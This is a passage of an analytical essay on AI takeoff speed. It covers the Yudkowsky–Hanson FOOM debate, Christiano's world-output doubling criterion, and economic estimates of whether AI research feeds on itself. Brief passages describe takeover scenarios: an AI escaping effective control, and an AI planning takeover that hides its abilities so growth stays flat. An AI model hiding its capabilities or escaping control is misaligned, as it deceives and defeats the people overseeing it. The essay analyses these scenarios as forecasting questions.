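Losing the bet does not make Yudkowsky's argument invalid. Suppose that his view of AI gave such fast progress in Go a probability of 10% and Hanson's gave it 4%. Both men should have bet against such progress, but seeing it happen would still favour Yudkowsky's view by a likelihood ratio of 2.5. However, nobody wrote down such figures beforehand, and people easily underestimate afterwards how surprising a result was on their own theory.

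The closest the 2008 posts come to a relevant prediction is Yudkowsky's statement that intelligence is about being able to learn things rather than knowing them. AlphaGo Zero fits that statement well, but it fits less well with his claim in the same list that a well-designed mind would need less data than a human does. The program played millions of games, and Silver and colleagues wrote that humanity's knowledge of Go also came from millions of games. The program learned much faster than humanity had, mostly because it could play so many games in a short time. Silver acknowledged in Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* (2017) that AI would have to learn from less data to handle real-world tasks more generally.

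If AlphaGo Zero had never got past amateur level without human games, Yudkowsky could fairly have defended his 2008 theory by saying that the program was irrelevant to FOOM because it lacked general intelligence and could not improve its own design. But if that defence would have excused a failure completely, the program's success should not count for much in the theory's favour either.

### Hanson's reply

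Hanson answered that the debate was about whether one system could outdo the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool, and he had never claimed that all of them had been found. He thought that broad abilities would still require complicated combinations of tools, with many details to get right, and that the best evidence on this would be how complex the broadest systems turned out to be.

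Hanson had distinguished between narrow and broad systems before AlphaGo Zero, so he did not invent the distinction to explain that result away. In 2011 he cited the extremely wide scope of intelligence as a reason to doubt that a few insights would be enough. After an earlier AlphaGo success, he compared human-level AI to a whole nation's economy and a Go program to one company's product. He also said he would change his mind if a dataset of software projects showed that some kinds of AI advance through unusually large and general innovations.

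In 2008, Hanson wrote that *most tools*, not only very broad ones, need thousands of small insights. If AlphaGo Zero had failed to learn Go without human games, he could naturally have cited the failure as evidence that accumulated human knowledge is hard to replace, so its success must count at least slightly against that view. The success is much weaker evidence about whether one project can pull ahead of the world, because Go has fixed rules, an exact score and no need for experiments outside the computer. Later games gave mixed evidence. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a game in which players cannot see everything, needed human data to get started.

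Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a special case. He suggested that anyone who relied on it should write down the new assumption, that the real world contains facts even a very fast AI cannot learn quickly, and watch for signs that this assumption is false. This is reasonable, and defenders of fast takeoff who rely on the opposite assumption should do the same.

### The reply to Chollet

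The dispute over AlphaGo Zero soon became part of a broader argument. In late 2017 François Chollet, creator of the AI programming library Keras, published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He argued in part that all intelligence is specialised, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem.

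In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answered that most of those possible problems have no pattern, while the real world has many. In his example, someone who has seen a possibly biased coin land heads M times and tails N times can estimate the chance of heads next time as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives 151/227, or about 67%. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than always guessing 73%. A person is more general still, because they would also notice if heads and tails alternated. The theorem therefore does not rule out one mind being much more general than another in the real world.

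This seems a good answer to Chollet's argument from the theorem. But Yudkowsky also changed what he was defending in his reply. Chollet had described a "seed AI", which starts slightly above human level and improves itself. Yudkowsky said he would now discuss "capability gain" in general, meaning how a system's power increases with more resources and further improvement. He gave Go as an example of fast gain without a seed AI.

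He made this change openly, so it is not monster-barring. But if the broader claim can draw on AlphaGo Zero, it must also count as evidence against it every area in which AI improved slowly despite large investments. Evidence that AI can gain capabilities quickly is also not necessarily evidence that AI research will accelerate itself.

The reply compared AlphaGo Zero with human civilisation, which also "taught itself" without help from aliens. The analogy is weaker than it looks because a computer can simulate the whole game of Go and play millions of games in days, while a chemist or an engineer often has to wait for real-world results.

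### What large language models add

Large language models learn by predicting text and can then do many kinds of work. They are a better test of the 2008 positions than Go programs because they are much more general. But they do not test everything in the debate, since Yudkowsky's main prediction was about what happens after AI can do AI theory.

The best case for Hanson starts with computing power. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that the computing power used to train AI systems doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, an increase of about 65,000 times. Hanson had written in 2011 that most AI successes come when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously. Yudkowsky's idea of an AI running on a desktop computer looks far off by comparison. Most developers also settled on one basic design, the transformer, so an improvement found in one laboratory can help others.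 Several rival companies now build models of similar ability. All of this is closer to Hanson's picture than to a small project with a secret insight.

Yudkowsky has replied that progress needed so much computing power because of researchers' "cognitive limitations", and that better researchers could have managed with less. This explanation reconciles his view with the evidence so far, but it can be tested. AI systems that are much better at research than people should find ways to build AI with drastically less computing power, and if they don't, he can't blame researchers' limitations again.

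The best case for Yudkowsky is that simple designs turned out to be very general. Cyc's hand-entered facts did not lead to general AI, while a single network trained on text learned to write, translate and program. Hanson had also thought that computer emulations of human brains were somewhat more likely to come first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, considers this less likely now that machine learning has progressed much faster. Yudkowsky has said that his position was again not extreme enough, because systems like GPT-3 generalised more, with less complexity, than he had argued they would. However, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found no clear prediction of this in the debate.

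It is harder to say whose view the evidence on human knowledge favors. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, which supports Hanson's emphasis on content. His 2011 suggestion that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong format now looks roughly right. But the models learn from human writing through a general method, as Yudkowsky expected, and developers now also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned.

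Overall, the evidence from language models makes a sudden jump by one small project less likely than it seemed in 2008. Yudkowsky expected gains to stay local because he thought insights would matter more than hardware and improvements would not spread. Neither prediction has held up well. Some commenters on the review defended the second, noting that companies mostly retrain their models from scratch and that two language models can't easily exchange what they have learned, but companies can still copy each other's methods.

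The same evidence counts only weakly against a software loop, because several companies with similar models could all speed up together. It also suggests that AI can become very capable without rewriting itself. Yudkowsky has concluded this too, and added that it makes it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at levels impressive but short of superintelligence.

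## World economic growth as a test of takeoff speed

In February 2018, Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. His prediction provided a numerical test that could settle the debate, which the 2008 exchange had not produced. Anyone can check it against published statistics, though people disagree about whether those statistics would show a takeoff in time.

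### What the criterion rules out

A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the current doubling time of world output as about 25 years, which corresponds to growth of 2.8% a year. The table applies the criterion to four invented growth paths.

| Growth in years 1 to 4 | Output after four years | Growth in year 5 | Kind of takeoff |
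|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 1.13 times | 100% | Fast |
| 5%, 12%, 25%, 45% | 2.13 times | 100% | Slow |
| 3%, 5%, 15%, 40% | 1.74 times | 100% | Fast |
| 3%, 3%, 3%, 85% | 2.02 times | 100% | Slow |

The first path would refute Christiano's prediction, and the second would refute Yudkowsky's that there will be no four-year doubling first. The other two paths show that the criterion is crude. Growth that climbs through 5%, 15% and 40% looks more gradual than growth that leaps from 3% to 85%, yet under the criterion the climb counts as fast and the leap as slow. Christiano also predicted that output would double over eight years before it doubled over two. That would rule out the last path, but also the second if growth had been 3% until then.

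A four-year doubling of world output would refute Yudkowsky's prediction as soon as it was complete, whether or not an explosion followed. Christiano's prediction would fail only if a one-year doubling, or some equally drastic event, came before a four-year doubling was complete. Continued growth near 3% would refute neither prediction.

Even a slow takeoff might give little warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple case where AI can replace people at any work, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year and, four years before the first one-year doubling begins, is about 1% of human output. AI then adds roughly 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% to total output in successive years. With ordinary human growth included, output roughly doubles over the first four years, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. But someone watching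 the growth figures would see nothing odd in the first year and have perhaps two years between the first clearly abnormal figure and the one-year doubling.

### Why output might not move first

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people were paying too much attention to economic growth. He cared most about the "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and loss of control might require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than workers at many jobs, and companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might win a political struggle well before that happens. Kokotajlo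 noted that European states ruled most of the Americas by 1700, while world growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

That argument is that growth gives poor warning of danger. Kokotajlo argued separately, using two scenarios, that growth is also a poor measure of takeoff speed. In one, new technology takes several years to spread, and AI research starts to accelerate itself in the meantime. By the time older inventions such as self-driving cars are common enough to affect the economy, far more powerful technology exists, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% without passing through 30%. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's criterion, although everyone had watched AI improve for years. In the other, a government suddenly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon escapes effective control, but its cost delays its effect on the economy, so output first doubles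 over four years and the takeoff counts as slow.

Kokotajlo proposed defining slow takeoff by five features of the period before the point of no return, including whether smaller failures give warning, whether several projects have similar abilities, and whether the world has become "crazy". He admitted that this definition is imprecise, which is a serious drawback in a test because two people could disagree about how crazy the same decade had been. He also thought the market value of leading AI companies, which is easy to look up, would be a much better indicator than world output.

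Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the criterion online that September. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, with no period of extreme growth first. He argued that slow adoption, regulation and bureaucracy keep AI's abilities from showing up in the statistics. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and the remaining delay was bureaucratic. He also argued that flawless translation software would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration, and that laws that stop people from building houses would stop AI from building them too.

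Yudkowsky was commenting on Christiano's 2018 essay, which had already allowed for some delay. Christiano argued that current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast to deploy, so the AI in between will take an intermediate time. In the conversation that followed Yudkowsky's comments, Christiano said his prediction would be wrong if AI were building a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star to collect its energy, in 2025. He also said his argument would not apply if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds, in which case he thought a sudden jump very likely. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff a probability of about a third, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave his criterion a 69% chance of being met.

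The same essay says output might also stay flat if an AI that planned to take over pretended to be less capable than it was. This possibility is harder to test than slow adoption, because a weak AI and a strong one hiding its abilities would have the same effect on growth. Only experiments on the AI systems could distinguish the two.

The way statisticians measure output could also hide a takeoff. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and the other half stays the same price. The same basket of goods then costs 55% of what it did. If the first half becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs about 50%. An enormous further advance in AI would barely change the measured cost, because nearly all of it would now come from the things AI cannot make cheaper.

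These problems have led some people to measure AI's abilities directly. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI *could* readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, even if nobody has adopted it. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests a separate term for a world that has very strong AI tools but has not become much richer. This would help, since "slow takeoff" currently describes both the technology and the economy.

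### Growth and ability in late 2026

According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, after 2.2% in the second. At the third-quarter rate, output would double in about 16 years.

The bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, then revised it to 4.3%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the increase partly to business investment in AI infrastructure and software. But the software revision mainly reflected new price data, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). Quarterly growth is also erratic. Brown's chart shows 0.1% in early 2025 and 4% a quarter later. Such figures are too noisy to show a small contribution from AI, but growth of 19% would be hard to miss.

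Output per hour worked is more informative than GDP, because building data centres raises GDP even if the AI inside them is useless. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) gave the first estimate for the year to the third quarter, and its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised the figure to 2.4%. Since late 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average of 2.2% since 1947.

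These figures are for the United States, and the criterion concerns the world. But the United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so for the world to grow at 19%, the rest of the world would have to grow at about 24%. Its actual growth is far lower.

Tests of what AI can do give a very different impression. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measured how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 thirteen months later.

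The index measures how well AI performs on projects it is given, so it doesn't measure how much paid work AI is doing. It also covers only freelance projects done at a computer, which are a small part of the economy. Slow adoption could explain why output per hour has barely changed, but so could the index's narrow scope. The gap is not yet much of a problem for Christiano either, because in the example where AI output triples every year, growth looks normal until AI produces several per cent as much as people do.

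### The sceptics' version

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known sceptical argument that AI will be adopted slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Electric motors took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades as well, since organisations and laws change slowly however good the technology is.

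Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be wrong if world output doubled between 2027 and 2031. It could still be right if AI completed every project in the Remote Labor Index, as long as most firms were slow to use it. Even if hospitals and factories adopt AI slowly, it could improve quickly inside the companies that build it, because they can use their own systems at once. Narayanan and Kapoor have other reasons to doubt that this would lead to an explosion, but growth statistics cannot test those reasons.

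Yudkowsky and these two sceptics therefore forecast nearly the same output for any year before a catastrophe. A year of ordinary growth is about equally likely under both views, so neither side can claim it as support.

### Is adoption lag a refinement or an excuse?

Both sides assume that economic output rises only long after AI's abilities do, so both have to answer the five questions about whether an assumption refines a theory or protects it.

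Kokotajlo wrote about the delay between AI progress and economic growth in 2020 and Yudkowsky in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about it more than a year before the latest figures, so none of them invented it to explain growth in 2026. People who expected growth to surge by now and began citing adoption lag only recently are in a weaker position. Kokotajlo reported an argument he had heard, and rejected at the time, that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to world growth of 8% a year by 2025. Growth came nowhere near 8%, so anyone who accepted that argument should now either give up most of their confidence in 2032 or admit that the link to growth was wrong.

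Other cases, such as the history of electric motors and the time regulators take to approve vaccines, also provide independent evidence for the delay. How long it lasts for AI is much less clear. Surveys of which firms use AI, and what stops the others, would be better evidence than the gap between test scores and productivity, since that gap is what the assumed delay has to explain.

The assumption that regulation and habit hold back output is useful only if it makes some outcomes unlikely. If it is true, gains should come first in lightly regulated work that firms can easily hand over to AI, such as software, and last in housing and medicine. Suppose that for five years AI could cheaply do nearly all remote work, yet productivity in software firms grew no faster than before. Regulation would then be a poor explanation, and a believer in fast takeoff who still relied on it would be making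 excuses. Five such years would not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the delay to last for decades, but they would have trouble explaining a rapid surge in heavily regulated industries.

Anyone who accepts that economic output lags far behind AI ability cannot treat a quarter of 4.3% growth as the start of a takeoff, or ordinary productivity growth as evidence that AI is weak. To find out whether AI research is accelerating, they have to look at research speed inside AI companies instead.

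Growth figures limit which beliefs about takeoff can be held together. If world output grew by about 3% in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by 83% in 2027 for a four-year doubling to finish before 2028. A forecast that AI will double output during 2028 is therefore almost certainly incompatible with a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, and anyone who still expects a slow takeoff should expect the first one-year doubling later than that. Each further year of 3% growth delays that expected date. Such growth is evidence against a gradual takeoff in the near future, but hardly any evidence against a sudden one.

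## Estimates of whether AI research feeds on itself strongly enough

Economic growth statistics provide little information about research inside AI companies, so economists have tried to model that research directly. They have mostly studied the software loop on fixed hardware. This loop speeds up only if the returns parameter, r, is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research input more than doubles software efficiency. Evidence that r is 1 or lower could therefore refute this version of the argument.

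### Where the condition comes from

Most of the models adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling S halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Let R be the amount of research input. The model assumes that

growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people who work on a problem at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and research input stays the same, each doubling of S halves the growth rate.

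When people do all the research, companies have to keep adding researchers to maintain the pace of progress. Growth is steady only if R^λ rises as fast as S^β, which means S grows λ/β times as fast as R. That ratio is r, so researchers can estimate r from the past growth rates of S and R. If research input and software efficiency both doubled every year, r would be 1.

If AI takes over the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate becomes c · S^(λ−β), which increases over time only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1.

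The table shows what this means if β is 1 and the first doubling takes three months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.6 months | 0.9 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 3.7 months | 19.5 months | 91 months |

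The total also depends heavily on the starting speed. If the first doubling took two weeks, ten doublings at an r of 0.7 would take about 14 months, even though progress would slow throughout. If the first doubling took two years, ten doublings at an r of 1.2 would take almost 12 years. So we can use r to tell whether there is an intelligence explosion, but we also need the starting speed to tell whether takeoff is fast.

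### Thorstad's case from diminishing returns

The philosopher Thorstad thinks defenders of what he calls the singularity hypothesis have badly underestimated how quickly research gets harder. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists his examples. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that even a small loss of research productivity in each round of self-improvement becomes large after many rounds.

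These examples show that β is positive, but r can still exceed 1 if λ is larger than β. A commenter on the summary explained without algebra that the research output of AI systems can grow faster than the difficulty of improving them, so improvement can accelerate even though each doubling is harder than the last.

Moore's law, which Thorstad also cites, shows that research productivity can fall steeply even when r is well above 1. Keeping up the pace took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. That is a little over four doublings of effort, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which gives an r of about 5. It doesn't follow that AI software has an r of 5, or that chips could have designed their successors. The fall in productivity does rule out acceleration with a fixed number of researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026)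 note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this holds in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Thorstad objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, and this reply does not answer that objection. Chips have 33 million times as many transistors as they did fifty years ago, without a matching increase in computers' intelligence. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence grows that slowly, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency might produce an only modestly smarter AI.

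Part of this objection depends on the choice of scale. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that chess ratings are logarithms of an underlying measure of strength. If a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Nobody has shown which scale is the natural one for intelligence.

The commenter also argued that defenders do not need AI to become vastly more intelligent, only to supply orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people do. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that AI could transform research, but it is a retreat from Good's argument, which was about machines smarter than people. Ord says that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion". He thinks they may still give a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on intelligence as well as efficiency whenever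 that was more productive.

Thorstad and his critics also disagree about how long acceleration has to last. One commenter thought a few days would be plenty. Thorstad replied that growth which accelerates for a while and then stops resembles human population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a sharp break in history. He makes a similar complaint about Chalmers's argument that Alan Turing was somewhat better at design than his peers and produced vastly more important designs. Thorstad objects that a single case from the early days of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries, is weak evidence about returns much later. This is a good objection, but it also applies to pessimistic estimates, because a low r today would not prove that r stays low.

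Thorstad also thinks an explosion is such an extraordinary claim that we should start by considering it very unlikely. The commenter replied that world economic growth has accelerated over the very long run, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern. But growth has stayed at a few per cent a year for decades, so that pattern only weakly supports an explosion now.

### Forethought's estimates

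In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated what would happen once AI could do all AI research. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they attributed half of recent AI progress to computing power and half to better software, then held computing power constant. Labour in their simulation rises in proportion to the level of software.

"How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" estimates that r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. It gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would produce more than three years' progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

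That range for r is consistent with almost every view of the subject. In the worked example above, where the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings would take less than four months at an r of 3.6 and about thirty years at an r of 0.4. If r is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, the probability that it exceeds 1 is 58%, so someone who started out undecided should hardly change their mind.

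The estimates vary widely because the history is hard to interpret. Economists have compared improvements in several kinds of software with the effort that went into them, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes the evidence as imperfect and mixed. This evidence also comes from years when AI companies were buying far more chips. If some of the progress that researchers credit to ideas came from running more experiments on those chips, r would be lower on fixed hardware.

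### What happens when chips are scarce

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A company with a million AI researchers and no additional chips might find that most of them are waiting to run experiments. Economists represent this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), meaning that a single number describes how easily one input can replace another. With equal shares for experimental computing power K and labour L, it is

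R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is 1, research input is the average of labour and chips, and labour can fully replace chips. As ρ falls, each input becomes a poorer replacement for the other. In the table, K and L both start at 1, and only labour increases.

| Labour | Research input at ρ = 0 | At ρ = −0.25 | At ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 5.3 times | 2.0 times |
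| 1,000 times | 32 times | 8.3 times | 2.0 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16 times | 2 times |

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour increases, so R approaches (½)^(1/ρ). This limit is 2 when ρ is −1 and 16 when ρ is −0.25. A small disagreement about ρ therefore makes a large difference to estimates of how much AI labour could achieve.

Once research input is close to its limit, better software no longer increases it, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, a sixteenfold rise in research input makes software grow sixteen times as fast at first. Each doubling of software then halves the growth rate, so growth returns to its original rate once software has improved sixteenfold, which would be an impressive gain for a year of research but far short of an explosion.

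The shortage matters well before research input reaches its limit. With equal shares, a 1% increase in labour initially raises research input by only 0.5%, so r would have to exceed 2 for progress to speed up. An r of 1.2, estimated from years when companies were adding both researchers and chips, would be too low.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace chips. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during this time, and a strong shift towards computing power in response would mean that the two are good substitutes. They compared research computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to computing prices to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ).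 Values above 1 mean that labour and chips are substitutes, and values below 1 mean that they are complements, so a shortage of one limits the usefulness of the other.

Their first estimate was 2.58, so chips would be no serious obstacle. They then changed one assumption. Realistic experiments need more computing power as AI models get bigger, so the relevant input may be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. On this assumption, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

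Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They therefore assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, but the second estimate depends on that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments used 90% of the computing power for research and development and final training runs used 10%.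 The difference between the two ratios would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

The two assumptions also reflect a disagreement about how research works. A skilled researcher can learn a lot from small, well-chosen experiments, and AI might do this far better than people. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and training a large model may be the only way to find out. A company could test this by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues recommend such experiments but warn that they would be expensive.

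### Estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues instead asked how much a more capable AI increases research effort and how much that effort improves the next AI. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests.

They first estimated that software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. They then found that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. From this they calculated that for progress to keep speeding up without more chips or people, those 4.5 points would have to at least double research effort, which is roughly 15% more research per point.

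They then compared the threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, a little over half the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

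The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, drew on the same group's model but was more sceptical, estimating that the loop would need to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. If the other values from Cunningham and colleagues are kept, this would mean that AI had made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. That range is not absurd, since it overlaps with the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in another survey. Most of the gap between a loop that is a little over half strong enough and one that is five to ten times too weak could therefore come from how much we trust people's reports of their own productivity.

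Using a different published estimate of how fast software improves can also reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but they also list one, covering more of the process of building a model, in which it rises tenfold. If research effort still triples, a tenfold rise makes r about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, so the loop would already be strong enough at 9%. If efficiency rises only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold is 18%.

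Naam said that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He also argued that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace. This fits the model well, because if software gets harder to improve, AI labour could contribute a lot while only replacing the extra researchers that companies would otherwise have had to hire. His claim that there were no signs of runaway acceleration needs some qualification. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic had recently made two years' progress in one. But a single doubling of speed can happen whether r is above or below 1.

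In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists who developed the model called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". They are least certain about how more capable AI affects the rate of algorithmic progress.

A strong loop could also run out quickly. Suppose that building an AI has two stages that cost the same, and AI researchers make one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by just under half, and making that stage even cheaper would save almost nothing. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short burst of progress a growth spurt. During one, the measured strength of the loop could be well above the threshold, and people who took this as proof of an explosion would be proved wrong within a few months.

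### Acceleration without a vertical asymptote

In the simple model, any r above 1 leads to infinite growth by a fixed date, as in the speed explosion that Chalmers described. In the worked example, where r is 1.2, software efficiency would become infinite after about 23 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, and he explains why it is harder to achieve than the equations suggest.

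The equations treat improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in rounds. In each round, researchers have an idea, test it, train a new model and put it to work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time stays above some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each round makes a finite improvement, so there is no asymptote.

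Suppose that an AI's ability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A². If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If it instead grows in rounds that each take one unit of time and add A², it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. Ability then grows much faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite.

Ord proves that an asymptote requires generation times to shrink so quickly that their total is finite, and ability to grow without limit. Generations that successively halve in length meet the first condition, but generations of length 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not, because their total grows without limit. The size of each improvement matters little. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could approach zero, since some steps, such as training a large model, will always take a while. He considers it plausible that progress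 would accelerate while AI shortened the generations, then settle into rapid exponential growth and finally level off.

This is a strong objection to predictions of a literal singularity, but a weak one to most forecasts of a fast takeoff. In the example with an r of 1.2, if every round doubles software efficiency and no round can take less than a month, the asymptote disappears, but the first ten doublings take only about five days longer. Ord also notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade's progress. That could produce a fast takeoff without an intelligence explosion.

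Ord's results imply that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out that growth will reach an asymptote, because that depends on the whole future course of the process. He still thinks that r above 1 over some period is limited evidence for an explosion, and that r below 1 is limited evidence against one. (He uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in the same cases.) He suggests that AI companies report their generation times, which would help show how much faster the loop could get.

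### Which versions an estimate could refute

If several good studies found that r was well below 1 with experimental computing power held constant, they would refute the claim that a software loop can keep speeding up on existing chips. A defender could still say that AI would find enough efficiency gains in a short burst, as in the example where the first doubling takes two weeks, but that claim about starting speed needs its own evidence. An elasticity of substitution close to zero would count even more strongly against fast takeoff, because it would rule out a large burst as well as sustained acceleration.

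Other feedback loops could still work even if both findings are correct. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a software explosion from one in which AI also improves chip technology, and from a "full-stack" explosion that involves much more of industry. Better AI also earns companies money to buy chips, which Cunningham and colleagues say is already happening. These loops could relieve the shortage of computing power, but they require new factories and power stations. A defender of fast takeoff who falls back on them should therefore expect a slower takeoff than before, rather than keep a forecast of a few months.

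These estimates are a poor test of the sudden jump Yudkowsky predicted. They all come from a period in which human researchers made many improvements, mostly small ones, whereas he expected the jump to begin when an AI could do AI theory itself. Any estimate of r from this period, whether low or high, is therefore only weak evidence about his prediction. The estimates also matter less for Christiano's economy-wide acceleration, because it does not depend on software alone.

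An r below 1 supports Naam's view that there will be no explosion soon, but not Thorstad's stronger claim that rapid growth could not last long enough at any point. Anyone who dismisses Forethought's central estimate of 1.2 because the data are poor has the same reason to be cautious about the 2026 estimates, which depend on staff surveys and a guess about how fast research effort has been growing.

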